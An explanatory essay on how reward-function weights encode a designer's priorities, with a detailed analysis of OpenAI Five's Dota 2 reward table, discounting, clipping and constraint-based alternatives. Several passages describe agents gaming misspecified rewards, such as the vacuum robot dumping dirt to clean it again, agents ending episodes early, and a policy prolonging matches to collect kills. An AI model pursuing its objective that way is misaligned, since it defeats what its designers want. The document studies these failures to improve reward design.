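# Reward functions as statements of value: how numeric weights encode a designer's priorities

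## What a reward function is

A reward function is a rule that gives a learning system a number for what has just happened. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that relies on such rules, the system acts, receives the number, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns a larger total. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and poker, cool data centres and drive simulated cars. In each case somebody first had to decide what would earn points, and how many. Those points set how much each event counts relative to the others, so they amount to a statement of priorities, even when the designer meant them only as settings to help the program learn.

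### One game, step by step

In a small example video game, two teams fight, each defending a base. A team wins when the other's base falls. If neither base has fallen after 1,000 time steps of, say, one second each, the match is a draw. A program, called an agent, controls one of the teams. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation (where the fighters stand, how much health the bases have left), chooses an action, and then receives a reward, which is always a single number. A whole match is called an episode.

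The agent's policy is how it chooses actions in each situation, and training consists of changing that policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define a policy as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For example, when two enemies approach, an agent might attack 70% of the time and retreat 30% of the time.

Training adjusts a policy to increase its return, the total reward over an episode. The same policy will earn different returns in different matches because opponents vary and luck plays a part. Policies are therefore ranked by their expected return, the average over all the matches a policy could produce. Utility theorists call the same idea utility, and control engineers call it cost, with the sign reversed.

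Usually later rewards count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. Small differences in γ matter a good deal. At γ = 0.99 a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of its face value; at γ = 0.999 it counts for about 74 per cent. The stretch of time over which rewards still count for much is the horizon. With γ = 1 nothing shrinks and the return is a plain sum, which is the easiest case for arithmetic.

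### The weighted sum

Designers who write a reward function by hand mostly write a weighted sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

R is the reward for one step. Each x is an outcome term, one thing that the function counts or measures in that step. Each w is a weight, the number that multiplies the outcome term before the terms go into the sum. For the game, a designer might fill it in like this:

| Outcome term | What it measures in one step | Weight |
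|---|---|---|
| x₁ | enemies killed | w₁ = 1 |
| x₂ | health the enemy base lost, in percentage points | w₂ = 0.05 |
| x₃ | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, otherwise 0 | w₃ = 10 |

If killing an enemy earns 1 and each point of damage to the base earns 0.05, a step in which the agent kills one enemy and does four points of damage to the base earns 1 + (4 × 0.05) = 1.2. Linear sums like this are common in practice. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions for self-driving cars, and all eight had started with a linear sum and then adjusted it by trial and error.

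Since the return (undiscounted, for now) adds up rewards, and each reward is itself a sum, the return of a match is the sum of each weight times its match total. A win with three kills and the enemy base destroyed comes to 3 + 5 + 10 = 18. A defeat with twelve kills and 40 points of base damage comes to 12 + 2 − 10 = 4, which ranks below the win. But a defeat with 27 kills and the same base damage comes to 19, which ranks above it. The three weights let enough kills make up for losing, though nobody wrote that down.

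*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the same form for driving, with terms such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. It shows that a policy's expected return equals the weights times the expected (discounted) totals of the outcome terms, so nothing else about the policy affects it. A policy that kills six enemies in every match therefore ties, on kills, with one that kills twelve in half its matches and none in the rest. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a similar tie in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence. A score for average cleanliness does not distinguish a cleaning robot that does a mediocre job all the time from one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks, though the owner might well care about the difference.

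### What the numbers fix

Multiplying every weight in the table by 10 makes a kill worth 10, a point of base damage 0.5 and a win 100. Every return becomes ten times as large, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any positive factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states formally that positive scaling preserves the set of optimal policies, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that it also preserves the ordering of all policies. The scale may still affect how smoothly a particular training algorithm runs.

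A weight has meaning only relative to the other weights, so a win's weight of 10 is uninformative until one knows that a kill's weight is 1. The three weights set two ratios, with a win worth ten kills and a kill worth twenty percentage points of base damage. Units can hide these ratios from a casual reader. If the designer had measured base damage as a fraction of full health instead of in percentage points, w₂ would be 5 instead of 0.05. Base damage would then look half as important as a win instead of negligible, even though the designer's priorities would be identical.

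Adding a constant to the reward at every step, by contrast, can change which behavior ranks highest. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 per step. If every match lasted 500 steps, every return would rise by 50 and the rankings would stay the same, but these matches end when a base falls. The 18-point win, if it took 200 steps, now returns 38, while a match in which the agent only keeps both bases standing for all 1,000 steps returns 100. Subtracting 0.2 per step instead favors short matches. The same win drops to −22, and an agent that lets its own base fall after 50 steps, without a single kill, finishes on −20. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the exact condition: a shift leaves the best policies unchanged if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed length meet this condition, but typical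 tasks that stop at a goal or a failure do not.

A finished episode earns no further reward, so an agent does better to continue if the remaining steps have positive rewards and to stop if they have negative ones. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates this effect in a world of three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. The best policy is to keep moving between the two states for as long as possible if every reward is +1, and to end the episode at once if every reward is −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows the same effect in less artificial settings, using a method that learns a reward by comparing the agent's behaviour with an expert's. With an always-negative version of that reward, agents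 tended to end episodes as soon as they could, and they failed to learn the task where an episode could end in several ways.

Designers also use the constant on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move using data on human motion, gives a fixed positive "survival" reward at every step to discourage behavior that ends an episode early. A maze designer instead subtracts 1 for every step before the exit, which makes the return equal to minus the time taken. Knox also reprints a published reward function for a car crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for each step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across, so 100 steps of waiting cancel the reward for crossing. It is hard to know from the table whether the designers would have agreed to that trade if it had been described to them that way.

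### What the table leaves out

The game's table has no row for the agent's own fighters. Leaving an outcome out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, which expresses indifference. Lost fighters still matter indirectly, since a dead fighter can't kill anyone or damage a base. But if sacrificing four fighters near the end of a match would take one more percentage point off the enemy base and have no later downside, the sacrifice counts as an improvement under the table.

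*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out electrical sockets, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Knox and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function includes progress but not the passengers' experience. The car may well learn to accelerate harshly.

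A zero is also ambiguous in a way other weights are not, because a designer who thought about lost fighters and decided they were irrelevant writes the same table as one who never thought about them.

### The reward and the designer's objective

The table is distinct from what the designer wants, although we have treated them as the same so far. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r* for the designer's preferences between outcomes and r̂ for the proxy reward that the agent optimises. r̂ only approximates r* because the designer's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the designer may also observe more than the agent does. For example, someone who watches the matches can see that the agent has become tedious to play against, but counts of kills and base damage don't record this.

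People can have an objective and still find it hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver balances on a highway: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They observe that a reward function would need weights that specify exactly how to trade these off. Although both could drive competently, neither believed he could confidently specify such a function for driving well.

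The approximation can fail at several points. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) divides the work into finding a task's fundamental objectives and outcomes that measure them, choosing which of those outcomes to reward, and fitting the weights. A designer might care about skilful play but find nothing to count except kills, or might reward the right outcomes but weight them badly. Researchers often skip these steps. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most report results on established benchmarks whose reward functions someone else has defined.

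Knox defines a perfectly aligned reward function as one that ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the people with a stake in them. Few tables of weights could fully meet this strict standard, and a rough match may be enough for many purposes. The question for anyone who writes or reads such a table is how closely its weights express what its author cares about.

### Rewarding what is wanted

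The standard textbook advice is to score an agent by what one actually wants in the environment, not by how one thinks the agent should behave. Russell and Norvig give this rule in *Intelligent Agents*, with the example of a vacuum-cleaning agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The agent can maximise that score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. With a rational agent, they write, "what you ask for is what you get". A point for each clean square at each time step would work better, since the owner wants a clean floor.

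According to Knox and colleagues, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, agree in almost the same words. Sutton and Barto add that knowledge about how to do a task well belongs outside the reward function, either in the policy the agent starts with or in its initial value function, which is its starting estimate of the return to expect from each situation. Knox and colleagues condense this to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", with exceptions only for thoughtful reasons.

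A designer who followed this advice strictly would remove the rows for kills and base damage unless they valued those things in themselves. A table with 1 for a win and 0 for everything else is also easy to read, because the expected return is the probability of winning. But an untrained agent may play for a very long time before it wins, and until then every match earns 0. Designers therefore add rows that reward steps on the way to winning, known as shaping rewards. A 1 beside "enemies killed" may then mean that the designer values kills, or only that the designer expected kills to lead to wins, and readers can't tell which from the number. The reward table for OpenAI Five, the system that OpenAI trained to play the team battle game Dota 2, has this ambiguity.

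## A published reward table: OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Computer-run soldiers, called creeps, leave each base along three paths, called lanes, and attack any enemies they meet. Killing creeps and enemy heroes brings gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which raises a hero's level. Towers and barracks guard the way to a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other side's ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions for each hero.

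OpenAI trained the system entirely on games against itself. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none, and OpenAI (2019) described it as the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game. Members of the public then played 7,257 games against it over four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of them, counting those the humans abandoned. Both sides chose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, which was the one large concession.

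*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI Five's whole reward function. It separately states the designers' objective, which was to maximize the probability of winning against professional players. Few papers publish both, and readers need both to compare the weights with what the designers wanted.

### The weights

These are the main rows. A team reward goes to all five heroes, and a solo reward only to the hero concerned.

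| Outcome | Weight | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | team |
| Ancient's health, from full to nothing | 5 | team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once | 5 | team |
| Dying | −1 | solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | solo |
| Last hit (the killing blow on an enemy creep) | −0.16 | solo |
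| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | solo |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | solo |
| Hero's health, as a fraction of its maximum | 2 | solo |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | solo |

The table is strange as a list of priorities. Destroying a barracks earns more reward than winning the game, taking the Aegis earns the same as winning, and killing an enemy earns a negative reward. The designers knew the game well, but anyone who took the rows at face value would conclude that they did not understand it.

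Some of the outcome terms are also more complicated than their names suggest. Each lost point of health reduces the reward more as the hero nears death. With the weight of 2, a hero loses 0.56 in reward when it falls from full health to half, and 1.44 when it falls from half to zero. The gold row counts only gains, so a hero loses no reward when it spends gold or loses some by dying.

### Why killing an enemy has a negative weight

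A kill gives the killer gold and experience, which each have their own row in the table. Suppose a kill yields 200 gold and 300 experience (round numbers chosen for the arithmetic). The gold adds 1.2 to the reward and the experience adds 0.6, for a total of 1.8. The kill row then subtracts 0.6, leaving 1.2. Berner and colleagues explain that the weight is negative because gold and experience already bring so much reward that the designers wanted to lower the total. A kill would reduce the overall reward only if its gold and experience together added less than 0.6, the reward for 100 gold alone.

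The last-hit row works the same way. Berner and colleagues report that it brings the total reward for a last hit down to about 0.4, so the rewards for gold and experience must add up to about 0.56.

The reward for an event is therefore the sum of every row in the table that applies to it, and a reader has to know the game to know which rows those are. The designers don't control all of that sum. Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, decides how much gold and experience a kill brings, and it changes the rules from time to time. The Dota 2 Wiki's *Experience points* lists, for a later version of the game, a bonus for killing a hero who is on a run of kills. The bonus for a level-20 hero with six kills in a row is 800 experience, which would be worth another 1.6 at OpenAI's weight. Such a rule change alters the reward for killing without changing any number in the table. OpenAI moved its system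 to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG.

### Sharing rewards within the team

OpenAI put the rewards through three further adjustments before training on them, and each changed what the weights were worth against one another.

One of them governs sharing. Write ρ for the reward that a hero earns by itself and ρ̄ for the average over its team. The hero then receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

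where τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that OpenAI named team spirit. At 0, every hero keeps its own reward and gets nothing from anyone else's. At 1, the five heroes split everything equally.

At full team spirit, one hero's death lowers the reward of each of the five heroes by 0.2, while a win still adds 5 to each. A win therefore offsets 25 deaths, rather than the five implied by the table alone. The same factor of five applies to every comparison between a team row and a solo row.

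Team spirit also rose from 0.3 to 1 during training, while the weight on dying stayed at −1. At 0.3, a hero lost 0.76 for its own death and 0.06 for a teammate's, so its own survival counted nearly thirteen times as much. By the end of training, the two counted equally.

The designers cared about the success of the whole team, which corresponds to a team spirit of 1. They started training with a lower value because a hero that receives a fifth of everybody's rewards has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. In short comparison runs, heroes with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first, but runs with higher values soon overtook them. Irpan (2018), commenting from outside the project, pointed out that this parameter was the only direct encouragement to teamwork, since the five networks had no communication channel. It seems to have been enough, as the Dota commentator Blitz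 compared the system to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy" after the June 2018 test matches.

### Subtracting the enemy's rewards

OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. This matches the game, where only one team can win and anything that helps one side hurts the other. OpenAI (2018) said the purpose was to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". With the subtraction, a team gains reward from gathering gold only if it gathers faster than the other team. Otherwise, both teams could keep collecting reward by leaving each other alone and gathering gold.

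The subtraction creates values that the table doesn't list. For example, the table has no row for losing, but each hero on the losing team receives −5 because the winners' average is 5. Winning and losing therefore differ by 10.

Subtracting the enemy average also changes the value of a kill. The victim's −1 lowers that average by 0.2, so each of the five heroes on the killer's side gains 0.2, for a team total of 1. After the killer's −0.6, the team is 0.4 ahead before any gold or experience, and the victim's lost health increases that lead. So although the kill row is negative, the table would reward killing even if kills brought no gold.

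### Scaling by game time

Heroes grow much stronger as a game goes on. One that struggles to kill a single creep in the first minutes can later kill a group of them with one stroke, so far more reward changes hands late in the game than early. Berner and colleagues found that training would otherwise concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

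0.6^(T/10)

where T is the time in minutes since the game began. After ten minutes the other rewards count for 60 per cent of their listed value, after twenty for 36 per cent, and after forty for 13 per cent.

| | At the start | At 20 minutes | At 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| Deaths that cancel a win, at full team spirit | 25 | 69 | 193 |
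| Gold that equals a win, at full team spirit | 4,167 | 11,574 | 32,150 |

The first column is partly hypothetical, since no team destroys a barracks in the opening minute. The table's strangest feature, that a barracks is worth more than winning, disappears about four minutes into the game, before any barracks fall. At 40 minutes, it takes more than six barracks to match the reward for winning.

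The stated purpose of the scaling was to balance learning between early and late play. As a side effect, it brought the reward closer to the designer's objective as a game went on, because it applied to every row except the one for winning. This is true of rewards at the moment they arrive. During training, the discount factor has the opposite effect, because it reduces the value of a win that is still far off.

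### The version of June 2018

OpenAI had published an earlier version of the table in June 2018, when the system was beginning to defeat amateur teams. Most of the weights are the same in both versions. A barracks at full health came to 6 in each, and the towers had the same values. The total for finishing off the ancient and winning was also 10 in both, but the earlier version gave 7.5 for the ancient and 2.5 for the win, while the later one gave 5 for each.

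The time factor was different in June 2018. It applied to all rewards, including the reward for winning, which changes the trade-offs a good deal.

| | June 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Victory at 20 minutes, with the ancient | 3.60 | 6.80 |
| Victory at 40 minutes, with the ancient | 1.30 | 5.65 |
| Barracks at 20 minutes | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Barracks at 40 minutes | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Under the older rule, destroying a barracks was always worth 60 per cent as much as winning at the same moment, whereas under the newer rule that share falls to 14 per cent by the fortieth minute. The older rule also made a win at 20 minutes worth almost three times as much as a win at 40, and made destroying a barracks at 20 minutes worth more than winning at 40. A professional team would accept neither trade, because slow and quick wins count equally in a tournament.

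The last-hit weight was +0.16 in June 2018 and −0.16 in 2019. If a last hit brought the same gold and experience in both periods, its total reward fell from about 0.72 to about 0.4. The explanations printed with the tables agree with the signs, which makes a misprint less likely. The 2019 note describes the last-hit weight as lowering the total, while the 2018 notes describe only the kill weight as negative. Berner and colleagues don't discuss the change.

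### Who chose the numbers

Members of the OpenAI team who knew Dota 2 well wrote the reward function at the start of the project. They rewarded things that players generally agree are good. In 2018, OpenAI described most of the terms as figures that human players watch to see how they are doing, such as net worth, kills and deaths. By June 2018 the team had adjusted the weights only a handful of times. Berner and colleagues later reported "minor tweaks when game versions changed" and judged that the initial choice of what to reward had "worked fairly well".

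OpenAI Five beat the best human team after training with these weights, so the weights were good enough for that. Nobody trained a second system at full scale with, say, half the reward for destroying a barracks, and the cost of a run made such a comparison impractical. We therefore don't know whether 6 was a good value for a barracks or whether 3 would have worked as well.

For part of the project, the code did not compute the intended rewards. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that a bug had been giving heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, and that the version with the bug had still beaten good amateur players. *Jsevillamol's Shortform* takes this as a hint, though "hardly conclusive", that mistakes in a reward may do less harm than people fear.

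### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also tried a small training run that rewarded the system only for the result of the game.

OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80 per cent of games. OpenAI's hand-scripted program, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scored about 100. The system trained only on results reached 155, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254.

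Its progress was much slower than that of a comparison run with the full table. From watching the games, the researchers thought it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. This fits a reward given only at the end. A decision in the third minute affects the result through thousands of later decisions, so the result gives little information about whether that decision was good. The effects of actions near the end are easier to judge.

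The two runs differed in horizon as well as reward. The win-only system had a horizon of an hour, and the other had one of 180 seconds. The longer horizon may account for some of the slowness, although a reward given only at the end of the game more or less requires one, because a result forty minutes away would hardly register with a 180-second horizon.

OpenAI had seen a similar pattern with an earlier program that played one-on-one. When rewarded only for winning or losing, that program learned about ten times more slowly and reached 70 on the experiment's TrueSkill scale, a semi-professional level. The best version with the additional rewards reached 90.

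Rewarding only wins was therefore enough to teach the system to play respectably. It is unknown how well this would have worked with ten months of training and the full computing budget, and Berner and colleagues considered the additional rewards important to their success.

### Which entries stated values

By the designers' own account, only the win row stated something they wanted for its own sake. A team spirit of 1 belongs with it, since they said that the whole team's success was what ultimately mattered. The subtraction of enemy rewards also belongs with it, because it reflects a fact about the contest. The row for the ancient's health is a borderline case, because reducing that health to zero wins the game, but partial damage to an ancient that survives had no value to them.

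The other rows were shaping rewards, meant to help the system work out which of its many actions had led to victory or defeat. Berner and colleagues modelled them loosely on potential-based shaping, which adds rewards in a way that is guaranteed not to change which policies are best, but that guarantee does not hold here.

The penalty for being in the wrong lane is the clearest example. The five heroes had started moving together along a single lane, which brought quick rewards but gave up the gold available elsewhere on the map. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to certain lanes and subtracting 0.15 from its reward for every second outside them, so seven seconds in the wrong lane lowered the reward slightly more than dying did. The lane restrictions and the penalty applied only during training, and a later test suggested that the penalty had done little good even there.

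The −1 for dying is better understood as a rough estimate of how much a death hurts a team's chances of winning than as a value placed on survival. Dead heroes in Dota 2 come back after a delay, and the stated objective gives no weight to keeping them alive. The rows for gold, towers and barracks are estimates of the same kind. Unlike preferences, these estimates can be wrong about the game. If sacrificing a hero in some situation makes victory more likely, then the −1 is a mistake, and the designers would want the system to make the sacrifice.

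Training, however, does not distinguish between weights that are estimates and weights that express values. Late in the project, a team member accidentally discovered that the network played better with 128 of its learned parameters set to zero, winning about 55 per cent of its games against the original version. Berner and colleagues believe months of training had not produced this improvement because it raised the win rate but left the total reward from the table about the same.

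## How weights become trade-offs

Training ranks policies by total reward, which depends on both the weights and how much of each outcome a policy produces. A weight of 10 on winning has little effect on the ranking when all the available policies win about equally often, while a weight of 0.01 on base damage can settle it when policies differ by thousands of points of damage. Reading a trade-off from a reward table therefore also requires knowing how much of each outcome the available policies produce.

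### Expected outcome counts

Let μᵢ(π) stand for the expected discounted total of outcome term i over a match in which the agent follows policy π. Abbeel and Ng's result, that expected return is the weights times these totals, can then be written as

expected return of π = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + w₃μ₃(π) + … = w · μ(π)

The numbers in μ(π) are the policy's expected outcome counts, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Policy π ranks above policy π′ exactly when w · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) is positive, so every comparison of two policies is a linear inequality in the weights. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact to search for a reward that fits a list of acceptable policies. Its algorithm computes how often each policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. It then sets up an inequality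 for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and solves all the inequalities together with a standard solver.

This invented example uses a version of the earlier game in which a base has many hit points and a team can also win by making the other side surrender. The reward is 1 for a kill, 0.01 for each point of base damage and 10 for a win. Nothing is subtracted for a loss, and there is no discounting. Policy A hunts enemy fighters and policy B attacks the base.

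| Policy | Kills | Base damage | Wins | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 40% | 20 + 1 + 4 = 25 |
| B | 5 | 900 | 60% | 5 + 9 + 6 = 20 |

Training on these weights favours A, which loses more often. The designer may have correctly read the table as making a win worth ten kills, but a match contains at most one win and any number of kills. B averages 0.2 more wins per match than A, which adds 2 to its return, while A's extra kills add 15. Damage has the smallest weight in the table but still contributes more to B's return than winning does.

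### How large a weight has to be

If the weight on winning is w, B's lead over A is −15 + 8 + 0.2w, so B overtakes A only when w is greater than 35. A designer who found this out by trial and error might settle on 50, which would be enough as long as A and B were the only policies the agent could find.

Suppose longer training then produces policy C, which prolongs matches to collect more kills. It averages 40 kills and 300 points of damage and wins 55 per cent of matches, for a return of 48.5 at the original weights. C beats A on all three outcomes, so it has a higher return than A under any positive weights. C also earns 29 points more than B from kills and damage combined. B wins five percentage points more often than C, which gives it an advantage of 0.05w, so B has the higher return only when a win is worth more than 580.

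| Weight on winning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 20 | 48.5 |
| 35 | 35 | 35 | 62.25 |
| 100 | 61 | 74 | 98 |
| 580 | 253 | 362 | 362 |
| 1,000 | 421 | 614 | 593 |

In general, if two policies differ by Δμᵢ in outcome i, the ranking flips at

wᵢ = −(the sum of wⱼΔμⱼ over all the other outcomes) / Δμᵢ

If the difference in the denominator is small, the weight must be huge. The designer can't calculate this weight without knowing which policies the agent will find, and a better learning algorithm may find more of them. The formula also shows which weights are worth changing. In the example, B becomes the best of the three if the weight on damage rises from 0.01 to just over 0.0575, or if the weight on kills falls below about 0.186. Both changes are far smaller than a 58-fold increase in the weight on winning. If a loss counted −1 instead of 0, as in the earlier version of the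 game, the two thresholds for the weight on winning would fall by half, to 17.5 and 290.

As the weight on one outcome varies, each policy's expected return changes along a straight line whose slope is the amount of that outcome the policy delivers. The best available return at any weight is given by the highest line. A single policy can remain best over a range of weights, and changing the weight within that range does not change the best behaviour. The best policy changes only where another line becomes the highest. A designer who raised the weight on winning from 10 to 100 and then to 500 would see no change and might conclude that the weight was unimportant, but raising it to 600 would replace C with B.

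At the corner, where the weight is 580, the two policies have equal returns, even though one gets 40 kills a match and the other gets 5. Imperfect training could then produce either policy.

The slope of the top edge never decreases from left to right, so raising a weight can't reduce how much of its outcome the best policy delivers. It might not increase that amount either, and the other outcomes can rise, fall or stay the same.

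### Step costs in a small grid

In a well-known example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot starts in a corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. Two neighbouring squares on the far side end the run, one worth +1 and the other −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and slips to each side 10 per cent of the time. The designer sets just one number, r, which is the reward for entering any other square.

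Without discounting, a policy's expected return is the chance of ending at +1, minus the chance of ending at −1, plus r times the expected number of steps. This is a straight line in r, so the best policy must hold over ranges of r and change at thresholds. Finding all the thresholds is an exercise in *Making Complex Decisions*, on the textbook's companion website. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the best policy in five cases, which don't cover every value of r.

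| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally makes for the nearest exit, even the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1, at some risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Prefers the safer side of the grid, even where that is longer |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk of ending at −1 |
| Above 0 | Never leaves the grid |

The robot's choice in every square stays the same for any step reward between −0.4278 and −0.0850, a fivefold range in the penalty. But halving the penalty from 0.04 to 0.02 changes the policy. At 0.02, a robot beside the −1 square drives into the blocked square repeatedly until it slips sideways, because that is the only move with no chance of ending at −1. It slips on one attempt in five, so escaping takes five steps on average, for an average total penalty of 0.1. At any step reward above zero, the robot does best to stay in the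 grid for ever.

A designer who chose −0.04 probably meant something like "don't dawdle", but the number also determines how much risk of disaster the robot accepts to save a step. The designer would have to solve the problem to find out how much.

### Time as a hidden weight

Discounting also changes the exchange rates, because it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on delay. Berner and colleagues define OpenAI Five's horizon as H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the step length of 0.133 seconds. A reward d seconds away is worth about e^(−d/H) of its listed value. With a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993), rewards lose half their value for every 125 seconds of delay.

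In OpenAI Five's reward, winning is worth 10 more than losing after the enemy's rewards are subtracted. The table below shows the present value of that difference 30 minutes before the game ends, and how much gold would earn the same reward immediately at the listed weight of 0.006.

| Horizon | Present value of the win | Equivalent in gold |
|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.00045 | 0.08 |
| 360 seconds | 0.067 | 11 |
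| 840 seconds | 1.17 | 196 |

With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win half an hour away counts for less than a single unit of gold. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the same win is discounted to about 0.12 of its full value. OpenAI Five's training began with a horizon of 60 seconds, which makes the win worth less than a trillionth of a point, and ended with 840. This change raised the value of a distant win from practically nothing to about 200 gold, without any change to the reward table.

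When Berner and colleagues continued training an agent with longer horizons than its original 180 seconds, it won more games against its earlier self, though the gains diminished towards the longest horizons they tried, of 6 to 12 minutes. But a long horizon was not essential, since Rerun, a second agent they later trained from scratch, won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds. Intermediate rewards, such as those for gold and towers, evidently gave Rerun enough guidance in the opening, when the eventual win counted for almost nothing. With poorer intermediate rewards, the same horizon could have been much more harmful.

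A discount factor can represent a real preference. Gao gives two reasons for discounting: people prefer to have the same reward sooner, and there may be no tomorrow. A factor of 0.9 can represent a 10 per cent chance at each step of not reaching the next one. Read this way, a 180-second horizon describes a game that could stop at any moment and lasts three minutes on average. Dota 2 games don't end like this, so the factor in OpenAI Five is better understood as an aid to learning. It still discounts penalties as much as rewards. Under the 180-second horizon, if an action causes a harm weighted −10 half an hour later, that harm counts for −0.00045 when the agent chooses the action.

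### Clipping

Some training programs also change the rewards before the learning algorithm receives them. Early agents for Atari games, which had to learn many games with different scoring systems, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Events worth 10 and 200 points then both earned 1, so the agent still learned to distinguish gains from losses but treated large and small gains equally.

In the invented game, clipping would reduce the 10 for a win to 1 and leave the other two weights unchanged. Policy C's return would become 40 + 3 + 0.55 = 43.55, and B's would become 5 + 9 + 0.6 = 14.6. The designer could no longer make B score higher than C by raising the weight on winning, because 580 and 5,800 would both be clipped to 1, but lowering the other weights would still work. Clipping also applies to the total reward for each step, so two kills in the same step would earn no more than one.

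Dividing all rewards by a common number, by contrast, doesn't change the exchange rates between them. OpenAI Five's training code divided rewards by a running estimate of how much they varied. A reader can't tell from the table of weights alone which of these treatments the rewards went through.

### A balance that no weights select

In the examples so far, some set of weights would have produced the policy the designer wanted, but sometimes no set of weights does. Suppose two outcomes matter and three policies are available, which deliver (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The designer wants some of each outcome and would choose (4, 4).

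With positive weights w₁ and w₂, the three returns are 10w₁, 4w₁ + 4w₂ and 10w₂. The larger of 10w₁ and 10w₂ is at least their average, 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is more than 4w₁ + 4w₂, so one of the extreme policies always beats the balanced one. As w₁ rises relative to w₂, the best policy switches directly from (0, 10) to (10, 0). If the balanced policy delivered (6, 6) instead, it would be the best choice whenever w₁ was between 40 and 60 per cent of w₁ + w₂.

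The point (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge. An agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between the two extreme policies gets (5, 5) on average, the midpoint of that line. A designer who cares only about averages over many runs should prefer the coin to the balanced policy, and so loses nothing by using a weighted sum. A designer who needs some of both outcomes in every run loses a good deal, because each run with the coin delivers none of one outcome.

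### Constraints, priorities and tiers

Other rules for combining outcomes can express this kind of demand. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines four such rules for an agent that receives a separate reward for each outcome.

| Rule | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| Constraint | By one outcome, among policies that bring another up to a set level |
| Strict priority | By the most important outcome, with the next one used only to break ties |
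| Max-min | By whichever outcome the policy serves worst |
| Thresholds | By the number of outcomes that reach their targets |

In the invented game, strict priority for winning selects B without anyone having to find the number 580. A constraint gives the designer finer control. "As many kills as possible, with at least 50 per cent wins" selects C, and raising the minimum to 58 per cent selects B. Constraints like these are also easier to discuss with the people affected by the result, because a required win rate can be understood without knowing the other weights.

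Each rule has drawbacks. Under strict priority, an agent would give up any number of kills to raise its win rate by a thousandth of a percentage point. Lower priorities matter only when higher ones tie exactly, which is so rare that they may never affect the choice. A constraint gives no credit for doing better than the limit requires.

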